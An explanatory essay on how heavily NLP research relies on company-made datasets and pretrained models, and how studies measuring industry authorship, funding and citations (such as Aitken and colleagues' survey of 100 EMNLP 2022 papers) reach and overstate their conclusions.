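# Industry-built datasets and pretrained models in NLP research: how much papers depend on them, and whether this steers research

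## What NLP papers take from companies, and why it might matter

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translating it, summarising it and answering questions about it. Most NLP papers report experiments, and few research groups build everything an experiment needs. They use artifacts, meaning datasets and trained models, from earlier work. Universities and publicly funded projects made many of the best-known early artifacts. Companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba now make many of the datasets and most of the large models. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, cite an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

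Some researchers see NLP's reliance on companies as a sensible division of labour, since companies pay for expensive datasets and pretrained models that everyone can use. Others worry that these companies will also end up choosing which questions researchers study.

### The parts of one paper

At EMNLP 2025, one of the main NLP conferences, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues presented *s1*, a paper on a cheap way to build a model that reasons through hard problems. OpenAI had released such a model, o1, in 2024. Its answers improved when it used more computation on each question, but OpenAI had not published the method. The *s1* group, based largely at Stanford University, was one of many trying to reproduce this effect, and it looked for the simplest method that would work.

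"s1: Simple test-time scaling" starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba trained and released for download. The model was then trained further on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, an early release of o1, by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics problems from an American high-school contest and a collection compiled by academics. The paper relied on three different companies for its starting model, worked solutions and comparison score, but not for its test problems.

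NLP papers draw on different companies, but many use the same kinds of components. One is the pretrained model, which somebody has already trained on large amounts of text and which others use as it is or adapt. The standard example is Google's BERT. To build it, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained a network to guess the originals from the words on both sides. This stage takes the most computing. Anyone who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative can then download the network, add a small output layer and continue training on labelled reviews, a step called fine-tuning. For a two-way choice, the new layer on the larger version of BERT has 2,048 weights, compared with 340 million parameters in the downloaded network. Fine-tuning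 adjusts all of them, but it is quick because it starts from Google's values. Devlin and colleagues estimate that any of their results can be repeated in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised AI processors, or in a few hours on a graphics card.

A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Researchers run their system on the test items and upload its answers to a website, which returns a score for each task and an average that determines the system's place on a public ranking. The correct answers for several of the tasks are kept private, which makes it harder to cheat.

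The prior best is the highest earlier score, which researchers compare with their own. When Devlin and colleagues submitted BERT to the GLUE benchmark, the prior best was 72.8, from OpenAI's GPT model. BERT scored 80.5, and they reported the 7.7-point improvement in their abstract.

A paper's reference list gives the sources of its models, datasets and comparison scores in the same format as work it only mentions in passing. Somebody has to read the body of the paper to tell which is which.

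How a company releases a model also affects what researchers can do with it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, and gives ChatGPT in a browser as an example. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights (the numbers that training produced), its tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), a description of its architecture, and code to run it, but the owner may still keep the training data secret. BERT and Qwen2.5 are open-weight models, and o1 is closed.

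In Michaelov and colleagues' scheme, a closed model is enough to show that some behaviour is possible. It is much less reliable for measuring how good a model is, because the owner can change the system without changing its name. Explaining why one system beats another is harder still, since a system may include hidden instructions, filters or a web search on top of the language model. A closed model is useless for research that traces a behaviour to particular parts of the network, which requires the weights and sometimes the training data.

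### Citing, using and depending

Citing a pretrained model is weak evidence of using it. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, collected 1.4 million in-text citations of pretrained models from papers across the sciences and sorted them by whether the authors only mentioned the model, ran it unchanged, or trained it further. They found that counting citations would have overestimated real adoption by 160 percent over five years.

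That figure is not a safe estimate for NLP, because the overcount is presumably smaller where most people who discuss a model also run it. Trišović and colleagues found adoption highest in linguistics, at 38 percent of papers in 2024, against 1.5 percent for science as a whole. Their method can also miss uses, because it classifies each citation from the few sentences around it. If a paper cites a model only in the introduction and reports running it ten pages later, the use goes unrecorded.

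A paper can use an artifact without depending on it. Aitken and colleagues define reliance as needing something so much that one could not succeed without it, so judging whether a paper relies on an artifact means considering the alternatives. Muennighoff and colleagues could probably have started from a different downloadable model, such as Meta's Llama, though that also came from a company. They could hardly have replaced o1-preview in the comparison, because o1 was what they were trying to match.

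Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that for researchers who probe newly released systems, the newest model is the object of study, not a design choice. For example, a group that wants to know whether ChatGPT gives bad medical advice needs ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean it would need ChatGPT to study something else.

Plenty of university groups have found the time and money to write new benchmark questions, but a newcomer cannot easily produce a test whose scores reviewers already recognise. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that this gives researchers a reason to keep using familiar benchmarks even where a new one might suit the problem better.

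### From the Penn Treebank to GPT-3

NLP researchers relied heavily on a few shared resources long before companies made most of the models. To build the Penn Treebank, a University of Pennsylvania team labelled more than 4.5 million words of American English with parts of speech between 1989 and 1992, and marked the grammatical structure of over half of the text. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, a report to the US Air Force office that had helped fund the project, Marcus (1993) wrote that about half the papers at a workshop on large text corpora that summer relied on the team's material. Most of the money came from American military research agencies, but General Electric had provided seed money. In the early stages, software from AT&T Bell Labs assigned the first part-of-speech labels, with an error rate of 3 to 5 percent, and human annotators then corrected them.

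WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, has a similar background. The psychologist George Miller began it at Princeton University in 1986. In *WordNet*, he described it as the main product of a research grant. Its sponsors over the years included the National Science Foundation, several military research offices and two private foundations.

According to Koch and colleagues, government agencies introduced benchmarking to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a period of disappointment and shrinking budgets, because they wanted a better idea of what their grants were buying. Researchers were being judged by funders' measures decades before the current argument about companies, so removing company influence would not necessarily leave academics to set the agenda alone.

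Companies have also borrowed from universities, whose datasets became standard in the field. In 2016, a Stanford group released SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 questions that paid online workers had written about Wikipedia passages. Each question's answer appears in its passage. Devlin and colleagues at Google later used SQuAD to show what BERT could do.

Companies got involved earlier with pretrained models. In 2013, Google researchers published word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. For some years there were good alternatives from outside industry. Stanford released GloVe in 2014, and in 2018 the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released ELMo, which also took account of the sentence around each word. Wang and colleagues built their own GLUE systems from these models. The best of them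 used ELMo and averaged 70.0, which was close to the 72.8 of OpenAI's GPT but far below BERT's score.

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT. Google had let anyone download BERT, but OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through its own service. It has since retired the original GPT-3 models, so, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, nobody can repeat the research that depended on them.

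Several of these artifacts could count as either university or company work, depending on how author affiliations are counted. GLUE had six authors, five at New York University and the University of Washington and one at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Aitken and colleagues count a paper as industry if at least one author has a company affiliation (an any-author rule), because they reason that one such author probably gives the whole team access to the company's resources. GLUE is an industry benchmark under that rule but an academic one under a majority rule, which goes by where most of the authors work.

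Neither rule accounts for funding or for the sources of the benchmark's data. Samuel Bowman, one of the New York authors, had support from Google, Tencent and Samsung. One of the benchmark's nine tasks uses a Microsoft dataset, another uses question pairs from the website Quora, whose staff gave the team access to private test labels, and a third reworks Stanford's SQuAD. The Penn Treebank would count as academic under both rules, despite its funding from General Electric. Aitken and colleagues, who also group government institutes with universities, accept that sorting by affiliation gives only an estimate, and they regard their figures as a lower bound on industry's presence.

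### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about companies' role in NLP usually make more than one claim. The most modest is that companies supply a large share of what papers cite. Counting can settle this if researchers state which citations qualify, how they classify a paper as industrial, and what share would be unremarkable. Aitken and colleagues compare the actual share with an expected share. If companies write a tenth of the papers in a given year, for example, one might expect about a tenth of the citations to that year's work to go to companies. In 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, they found that companies' share of citations was at least three times the expected share. This comparison is rough because citations to models and datasets concentrate on a few popular items, whoever makes them. A couple of very successful company models could therefore push the share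 far above expectation even if companies contributed little else.

To say that researchers could not do without these artifacts is a bigger claim, and it is hard to test with published papers because conference proceedings hold only the work that reviewers accepted. If nearly every accepted paper uses a company's model, reviewers may be rejecting papers that don't, or the model may be free and good enough that few researchers avoid it. Rejected submissions would help distinguish these explanations, as would evidence of what researchers did when a company withdrew a model or raised its price. The cost of a substitute also matters. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $1.3 million to train a model of 11 billion parameters, which is beyond most university groups, but a group that can download a public model of similar quality does not need to train one.

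Critics worry most that dependence on companies changes what researchers study, which they call capture. Showing this requires a comparison with the research people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. Aitken and colleagues say that their figures do not prove capture. They suggest comparing periods when industry's presence was large with periods when it was small, or comparing subfields that differ in the same way.

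A high share of citations cannot replace that comparison. GLUE includes datasets from Microsoft and Quora because Wang and colleagues looked for existing datasets that NLP researchers already considered challenging and interesting, so at least by their account, the benchmark followed the community's interests. It is easier to see how dependence on closed models could change what researchers study, because some questions become impossible to pursue. An outside researcher cannot trace how o1 works internally, for example. The same researcher can ask that question of Qwen2.5, though, and finding out whether many give up instead would take a study of what people work on.

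A low share would not rule out steering either. OpenAI's o1 is one of many references in the s1 paper, and Muennighoff and colleagues could not build on its weights because the model was closed. Yet o1 set off the wave of replication attempts that included their paper. Those groups might have taken up the same question anyway, since spending more computation on each answer is not an especially unusual idea, but citation counts cannot show whether they would have.

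## Counting industry authors and funders

Whether companies receive an unusually large share of citations depends on how much of the research they write. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues collected 78,187 papers, published between 1965 and 2022, from the ACL Anthology, the public archive of the main NLP conferences and journals. They searched the authors' affiliations for the names of the 100 largest listed technology companies and counted a paper as industry if any author had a match. By this count, industry's share of papers was 1.5 percent in 1995, 5 percent in 2017 and 14 percent in 2022. Aitken and colleagues compare citations against this count.

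The share was much higher at the main conferences. At ACL, the field's flagship meeting, it rose from 5 percent in 2013–2015 to 20 percent in 2019–2021. At EMNLP, it rose from 3 percent to about a quarter over roughly the same period.

### What the company list leaves out

Abdalla and colleagues used a stock-exchange list to avoid the appearance of picking companies to suit the result, and so that others could repeat the count. The list omits OpenAI and Hugging Face, which distributes many of the models and datasets that researchers download, because neither is publicly traded. It also omits some large companies outside the United States. Affiliations had to be extracted from PDFs by software, which works badly for older papers, and papers with unreadable affiliations were presumably counted as academic. Other errors probably overcount industry papers, since the search pattern printed for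 Meta tolerates two wrong letters and can therefore match "data".

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, used a broader search and found a much higher share of papers with company authors. They searched 58,687 Anthology papers for corporate abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" as well as brand names, including OpenAI. They checked and adjusted the search patterns until more than 99 percent of affiliations had a label, and they dropped papers whose affiliations they couldn't read. Over the whole period, 27.65 percent of papers had at least one company author. For 2022 the share was 36 percent, while Abdalla and colleagues found 14 percent for that year, even though they used largely the same archive and also counted any paper with at least one company author.

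The two counts also differ on how fast industry's share grew. Abdalla and colleagues report that it nearly tripled between 2017 and 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg report that it passed 25 percent around 2018, so it grew by less than half before its 2022 peak. One likely reason for the difference is that the list of 100 companies dates from October 2022. It favours companies that had become large by then and omits any that did NLP research in the 1990s or 2000s and later shrank or closed. The narrower count therefore tracks the rise of today's technology giants, and the broader count is a better guide to how much NLP research involves companies of any kind.

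Bosten and Kleinberg say every paper with a company author has a conflict of interest, meaning only that the author has an interest that could interfere with their judgement, not that it did. Their worry comes largely from medicine, where studies with drug-company funding more often favour the company's product. They did not test whether company authors in NLP choose different questions or report results differently. They point out that ACL conferences don't require authors to declare such interests, and suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

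### Most company papers are joint papers

Of the papers Bosten and Kleinberg studied, 1,574 (2.7 percent) had only company authors. About nine in ten papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry.

The result therefore depends on whether a study counts papers or authors. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, counted authors. In 17,783 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL (the North American conference) between 2000 and 2022, companies accounted for 19.8 percent of the author records and universities for 69.9 percent. At the same three conferences, over a period two years longer, Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on 30 to 35 percent of papers. Counting papers suits Aitken and colleagues' interest in who has access to company resources, while counting authors gives a better indication of who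 does the work.

University researchers also seem to lead most of these collaborations. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that first authors at two general AI conferences from 2010 to 2023 were mainly academics. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work. But first authorship doesn't show who chose the topic, since the first author may be a student working on a company's project.

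Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large companies collaborated mostly with elite universities. They used the sudden success of deep learning after 2012 as a natural experiment. Few people had expected graphics processors to become so useful for AI, so universities had not had time to prepare. If computing power mattered, universities with little of it should have fallen behind. Large technology companies and elite universities gained ground, while hundreds of mid-tier and lower-tier universities lost it.

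Ahmed and Wahed call this "crowding out" and attribute part of it to unequal access to computing. Their evidence covers who gets into the leading conferences across computer science, not just in NLP. A university that is crowded out might change its research, or it might keep studying the same questions and publish in less prominent venues.

### Company money in academic careers

An affiliation shows where an author works at the time of the paper, but not whether a professor's last grant came from Google or a doctoral student spent the summer at Microsoft. To find such ties, Abdalla and colleagues picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022 and looked up those authors' CVs and web pages. Some authors withdrew and others could not be contacted, which left 681.

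| Authors at ACL 2022 | All | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a company affiliation | 30% | 35% | 31% | 19% |
| Faculty who had received company grants or awards | 66% | 72% | 69% | 38% |
| Students with a company internship or scholarship | 74% | 81% | 75% | 65% |

European professors were much less likely than American or Chinese professors to have received company money, but the gap was small among students. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger European researchers may be more willing to take it, or more dependent on it. Another possibility is that internships are easier to get than grants.

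These percentages leave out people whose pages gave no information. Researchers with many company ties might advertise them as achievements or keep quiet about them, so the percentages could be too high or too low. A second annotator checked 20 of the CVs and agreed with the first 85 percent of the time on whether the author had received company grants or awards, and 71 percent of the time on internships. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had found a page the other had missed.

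The grant figure also counts a professor who won a small award ten years ago the same as one whose whole laboratory is funded by companies. The 66 percent therefore measures how common ties to companies are, not how much professors depend on them.

### Funding that papers acknowledge

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) used the publication database Scopus to look for company funding in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, including ACL and EMNLP. Scopus extracts funders' names mainly from acknowledgements. The share of papers with a company listed as a funder rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. For the NLP conferences, the average over 2018–2022 was 11 percent.

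That is about half the share of ACL and EMNLP papers that had an author from one of the 100 largest technology companies. The two methods count different papers. Google employees don't normally acknowledge their salaries as funding, so a paper written entirely inside a company may well appear in Scopus as unfunded. A paper by a university team with a Google grant counts as company-funded but has no company author. Authors also forget to mention grants, and they may not list free computing time or early access to a model as funding.

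The fall after 2020 is therefore not good evidence that companies were withdrawing from research. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies were moving away from conferences and releasing work directly, as Meta did with LLaMA and OpenAI with GPT-4, and also mention cost-cutting. In NLP, however, Bosten and Kleinberg found that company authorship was at its highest in 2022. Cuts to outside grants, or less consistent acknowledgements, seem to fit the NLP numbers better than companies moving away from conferences.

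Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the group's papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each.

| Funder acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers |
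|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

This ratio is biased in favor of small groups. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. Splitting the publicly funded papers at random into five groups, each about the size of the company-funded group, would probably give each group a score above 4 percent, because the citation threshold would be lower. Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median for company-funded papers is still about twice that for publicly funded papers.

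Funding may not cause that lead, since companies can choose to support researchers who are already successful. Gnewuch and colleagues give a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. They say this accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2 percent.

Their claim that company-funded research is "increasingly insular" is weaker. In 2022, an average of 15 percent of the references in company-funded papers were to other company-funded papers. That share had grown by 41 percent since 2018, but the share of references to company-funded papers also grew by 44 percent in publicly funded papers and by 39 percent in papers without funding. Company-funded papers cited one another 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups would predict, but the other two groups showed an even stronger preference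 for papers from their own group.

A similar problem affects the finding that company-funded papers cite more recent work. Their references were 4.8 years old on average, compared with about 5 years for papers without funding, a gap of three or four months.

### After 2022, and outside the Anthology

The steep rise in company authorship seems to have stopped around 2022. In 2024, the last year in Bosten and Kleinberg's figures, just over a third of Anthology papers had a company author, no more than at the peak in 2022.

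Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found a similar plateau in AI preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. They used a language model to classify preprints from 2021 to 2025 by author affiliation. It could not classify about a third of them, so they checked 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand and scaled up the results. Their adjusted counts imply that between 32 and 36 percent of preprints had a company author each year. Because the samples were so small, the 2025 figure could easily be off by five points in either direction, so the differences between years mean little.

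Although the share stayed flat, the number of preprints with a company author rose from about 4,500 in 2021 to 16,300 in 2025, on the same adjusted counts, because AI research was growing so fast. Among preprints in computational linguistics, the category that covers NLP, 23 percent had both company and university authors. That figure excludes papers with only company authors, so it can't be compared directly with the Anthology figures.

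Universities have kept pace partly by publishing more about large language models, even though companies build nearly all the largest ones. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks institutions by how many papers they published on these models. Google came first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, but universities including Tsinghua, Stanford and Washington gradually passed the companies. Most of these are well-resourced universities, the kind Ahmed and Wahed had already found gaining ground.

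The Anthology is also becoming a less complete record of the field. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established NLP researchers and found that NLP venues' share of their output held at nearly 80 percent until 2020, then fell to 63 percent by 2025. The share at general machine-learning venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2025. Among newcomers who started publishing in 2019, 84 percent placed most of their first three lead-author NLP papers at NLP venues, compared with 74 percent of those who started in 2024.

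Jurgens used a language model to identify NLP papers by their titles and abstracts. The model also included some general machine-learning papers, so the shift may be a little smaller than it looks. Authors still have a good reason to move to general machine-learning venues, since Jurgens estimates that NLP papers there receive 75 to 118 percent more citations than papers on similar topics at NLP venues.

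This could make Anthology counts of company authors too low or too high, depending on whether company or university authors are leaving faster. OpenAI published GPT-3 at NeurIPS, which suggests that some of the most influential company work was never in the Anthology. But Jurgens did not separate company authors from university ones, and a few famous papers don't reliably represent the rest. Sorting the author affiliations on the roughly 9,700 NLP papers that Jurgens identified at general machine-learning venues would give a much better answer.

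## What 100 NLP papers from 2022 cite

The author affiliations on an NLP paper don't show who made the models, datasets and comparison scores it uses. To find out, Aitken and colleagues read 100 papers drawn at random from the 829 in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2022. They listed the earlier work that each paper's experiments used, then looked up where its authors were employed. Their main claim, presented at ACL 2024, was that companies' share of these citations was at least three times the expected share. That ratio depends heavily on how they set the expected share, and it shrinks a lot when the two sides of the comparison are matched more closely. Their finding about pretrained models is more robust.

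### Four kinds of citation

Most references in a paper are background, so Aitken and colleagues kept only the kinds they thought mattered most for the direction of research and for getting published. They recorded each paper's pretrained models and datasets, the previous best results it compared itself with, and another kind of score, which they call the full setting.

Only papers that work under a restriction have a full setting. For example, a paper might propose a way to adapt a large model by changing 1 percent of its parameters. The prior best is then the best score from other methods that change very few parameters. The paper will often also report the score from adjusting every parameter, as an upper bound that the new method isn't expected to beat. That upper bound is the full setting, and Aitken's group wanted to know whether it usually came from a company.

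They left out anything cited only in an appendix. They also left out architectures (network designs, as opposed to trained networks), because a design is often cheap to copy, while training it can be very expensive. Leaving out architectures lowers industry's share because it removes the Transformer, the 2017 Google design that both BERT and GPT use.

If somebody had made a pretrained model by training an older model further, they added the older model to the list too, and repeated this step until they reached a model trained from scratch.

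They then used the any-author rule to classify the 100 papers and the work they cited as academic, nonprofit or industry. A paper with no company author but at least one nonprofit author counted as nonprofit. Of the 100 papers, 50 were academic, 6 nonprofit and 44 industry.

| Citations recorded | In academic papers | In nonprofit papers | In industry papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 97 | 6 | 78 | 181 |
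| Datasets | 174 | 9 | 141 | 324 |
| Prior bests | 743 | 15 | 700 | 1,458 |
| Full settings | 115 | 4 | 230 | 349 |

Prior best results outnumber everything else because they are counted once per score, and the average paper reported 14 scores. A paper that beats the same Google system on 14 scores can therefore add 14 industry citations to the total.

### Companies' share, year by year

Aitken and colleagues calculated industry's share of the citations for each year in which the cited work came out. The yearly shares fluctuated, especially for older work, so they smoothed them with a Gaussian filter with a width of 2.5 years, which replaces each year's value with a weighted average of that year and its neighbours. If they kept the software's default treatment of the last year in a series, about 31 percent of the smoothed value for 2022 comes from 2022 itself, 26 percent from 2021 and the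 rest from earlier years.

Smoothing is reasonable for showing a long-term trend, but it hides how few citations there are to work from the earliest and latest years. A year with three citations counts as much in the average as a year with 300. Few papers in 2022 still used work from the 1990s, and EMNLP papers could only cite 2022 work that came out before they were finished.

Industry's share of citations exceeded the expected share in every year and rose over time. For work from 2022, companies had a majority of all four kinds of citation. The expected share for that year was 13.3 percent, which is Abdalla and colleagues' figure for industry's share of Anthology papers. Aitken and colleagues plotted the citation shares as curves without printing the values, so they give nothing more exact than "a majority".

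They describe the rising curves as a sign of increased reliance, but all 100 citing papers are from 2022, so the curves don't show what researchers relied on in 2012 or 2017. Of the work that researchers used in 2022, recent work was more likely than old work to come from companies. Some once-popular datasets and models are no longer used, so the old work still cited in 2022 may be quite unlike what people cited at the time. Finding out whether reliance has grown would take similar samples from earlier conferences.

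### Nearly everyone uses a pretrained model

Of the 100 papers surveyed, 87 used at least one pretrained model. Because the sample is small, the share among all 829 papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 92 percent. Academic and industry papers used pretrained models about equally often (43 of 50 and 38 of 44). Aitken and colleagues say that nearly all pretrained models come from companies, and conclude that nearly all NLP research now has an industry component. Dong and colleagues have since extracted model names from 74,029 Anthology papers, a much larger sample.

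Reusing earlier work is common in NLP. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) reports a manual reading of 355 NLP papers from 2015 to 2023, of which 98.9 percent reused earlier data, code or models. The sample includes about the same number of papers for each class of languages, so English probably makes up a smaller share of it than of the field as a whole.

Those papers reused code more than anything else, including Hugging Face's libraries and older toolkits such as NLTK. Aitken and colleagues recorded whether papers released their own code, but not whose code they used. Hugging Face is a company, so their study may have missed one of the most common ways papers depend on industry.

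Academics cited academic models, datasets and previous best results somewhat more often than company authors did, and company authors were somewhat more likely to cite company work. The exception was academic full settings, which academics were not the group most likely to cite. Aitken's group find the general pattern unsurprising, since people at similar institutions tend to work on similar problems. For pretrained models, though, both academics and company authors overwhelmingly cited companies.

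This preference affects the yearly curves, which pool all 100 papers. Company authors wrote 17 of the 39 papers that claimed a record under a restriction, but company papers supplied 230 of the 349 full-setting citations. Industry's majority there could come largely from companies comparing themselves with other companies. The survey's stated purpose was to measure academia's reliance on industry, so curves for the 50 academic papers alone would have been more useful.

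### Who improves more on the prior best

The 100 papers contained 73 claims to a new state of the art, meaning the best score so far. Of these, 34 were for the best score ever on a test, and 39 were for the best score under some restriction, such as learning from only a few examples. Universities and companies made nearly the same number of claims (18 and 16 for all-time records, 18 and 17 under restrictions). Aitken and colleagues also checked whether universities or companies made larger improvements.

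For each score, they used this formula:

relative gain = (new score − prior best) ÷ prior best

Going from 2 to 4 is therefore a gain of 100 percent, and going from 80 to 82 is a gain of 2.5 percent, although both are improvements of two points. They averaged the gains within each dataset and then across a paper's datasets, so that a dataset with ten scores would not outweigh a dataset with one. A paper that reported both of these improvements, on separate datasets, would have an average gain of 51 percent, nearly all of it from the dataset on which earlier systems had scored only 2.

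For measures where lower is better, such as error rates, they swapped the old and new scores in the formula, so cutting an error rate from 10 to 5 counts as a gain of 100 percent rather than 50. When the prior best was zero, they set the gain to 100 percent whatever the new score was, to avoid dividing by zero.

| Average improvement per paper | Academia | Nonprofit | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
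| All-time records, relative gain | 7.0% | none | 15.7% |
| Restricted settings, relative gain | 16.8% | 26.6% | 39.2% |
| All-time records, points | 2.8 | none | 2.0 |
| Restricted settings, points | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

Industry's improvements were more than twice as large as academia's in relative terms. In points, academia was slightly ahead on all-time records, and industry was slightly ahead under restrictions. The two measures could differ this way if company papers tended to start from lower previous bests, where the same gain in points is a much larger percentage.

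The gap in relative gains between industry and academia doesn't depend on one or two extreme results. The largest gain under a restriction was 255 percent, from a company paper on a multilingual model, and the next largest was 148 percent, from an academic paper on dialogue. Without these two papers, the averages would be roughly 25 percent for industry and 9 percent for academia. Aitken and colleagues had already removed three papers with gains above 2,000 percent, two from companies and one from a university. One of these had compared its method with a baseline that scored close to zero. None of the three gains was unusual when measured in points.

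Aitken's group suggest, based on the percentages, that academic claims are weaker and that universities could gradually drop out of the competition for top scores. They interpret the points differently, suggesting that companies may prefer new tasks, or be better at them, while academics stick to established benchmarks. That would explain the low starting scores, but they did not compare the ages of the tasks that companies and academics chose. They did find that the baselines in the ten papers with the biggest relative gains were slightly older than those in the ten with the smallest, dating on average from January 2020 rather than August 2020, but both sets mix academic and company papers.

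Points are not a neutral unit either. If the scores are accuracies, a rise from 80 to 82 percent removes a tenth of the remaining errors, while a rise from 2 to 4 percent removes about a fiftieth. The first improvement is 40 times smaller than the second as a relative gain, but about five times larger as a share of errors removed. Because the choice of unit can reverse the ranking, the survey provides no good evidence that companies make bigger advances than universities.

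### Three times which share?

The expected share should be what companies would receive if researchers used company and university work at the same rate. The 13.3 percent figure is a poor estimate of this because Abdalla and colleagues counted only the largest listed technology companies, while Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit company. A dataset paper from Hugging Face, for example, could raise the actual share but not the expected one.

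If companies received 50 percent of the citations to 2022 work, about the smallest share that fits the word "majority", the ratio of that share to the expected share depends on how the expected share is calculated.

| Yardstick for 2022 | Industry's share of papers | 50% divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Anthology, 100 largest listed technology companies | 13.3% | 3.8 |
| ACL venues and workshops, any company (Bosten and Kleinberg) | 36% | 1.4 |
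| The 100 sampled EMNLP papers, any company | 44% | 1.1 |

With the sample's own 44 percent as the yardstick, no result could have reached "three times", because that would be 132 percent of citations.

The figure from Bosten and Kleinberg differs from the 13.3 percent mainly because it includes companies of any kind, so it isolates the effect of how a company is defined fairly well. Most of the excess disappears when both sides of the comparison use a similar definition.

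Moving from 36 to 44 percent raises a different question, whether to compare cited work with all NLP papers or only with those at a leading conference. Bosten and Kleinberg found that 35 percent of EMNLP papers from 2000–2024 had a company author, compared with 18 percent of workshop papers. If researchers take most of their models and datasets from papers at the leading conferences, companies' share of papers at those conferences is the better baseline.

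That comparison can hide some of the companies' advantage, though. If companies get more papers into EMNLP because they have more computing power, their share of EMNLP papers already reflects that advantage. The whole Anthology is a sensible baseline for asking whether companies supply more of the field's materials than their share of its papers would suggest. The leading conferences are a better baseline for asking whether researchers prefer company artifacts to equally prominent academic ones.

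Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that EMNLP papers also cite work from outside the Anthology, such as image models. They consider the Anthology an adequate proxy because NLP papers mostly cite other NLP papers and industry's presence has grown at other AI conferences too. The Anthology was probably becoming a less adequate proxy as NLP authors moved to general machine-learning conferences.

They found a company author on 44 percent of their papers, and describe this as a rise from the 24 percent that Abdalla and colleagues found for EMNLP in 2019–2021. Some of the difference probably comes from their definition, which counts more companies than Abdalla's. Chance could also account for some, since another random sample of 100 papers could easily have contained 35 or 53 with a company author.

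### One company author is enough

Under the any-author rule, papers with more authors are more likely to count as industry. Suppose each author has a 10 percent chance of working at a company, independently of the others. A paper with three authors then has a 27 percent chance of including a company author (1 − 0.9³), and a paper with eight has a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸), even though the share of company employees among all authors is the same.

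Colleagues write papers together, so real co-authors are not independent and the true effect is smaller. But it would still inflate the ratio if papers that introduce popular models and datasets have more authors than the average Anthology paper. That seems likely for big projects, although Aitken and colleagues don't report team sizes.

As a check, Aitken's group repeated their analysis under the majority rule. The number of industry papers in the sample fell from 44 to 23, so company authors were in the minority on nearly half of the papers first counted as industry. The group report only minor variation in the main results, though they call the pattern "less pronounced" in an appendix.

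This check is stricter on their claim than necessary. They applied the majority rule to the citations but kept the any-author rule for the expected share, because Abdalla and colleagues had reported that share only under the any-author rule. If the majority rule reduced industry's share of the whole Anthology by the same proportion as in the sample, the expected share would fall from 13.3 to about 7 percent.

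Several other results change more than the citation curves do.

| | Any-author rule: academia | Any-author rule: industry | Majority rule: academia | Majority rule: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 50 | 44 | 72 | 23 |
| All-time records | 18 | 16 | 29 | 5 |
| Records in restricted settings | 18 | 17 | 26 | 10 |
| New datasets | 10 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| New pretrained models | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
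| Interpretability and analysis | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Papers with public code | 94% | 75% | 86% | 78% |

Companies introduced more datasets than universities and more than twice as many pretrained models under the any-author rule, but universities introduced more of both under the majority rule. Even under the majority rule, company papers were more likely to contain a new dataset (10 of 23, against 16 of 72 for universities), which fits Aitken and colleagues' suggestion that companies can better afford to collect and label data. The gap in public code shrinks from 19 percentage points under the any-author rule to 8 under the majority rule.

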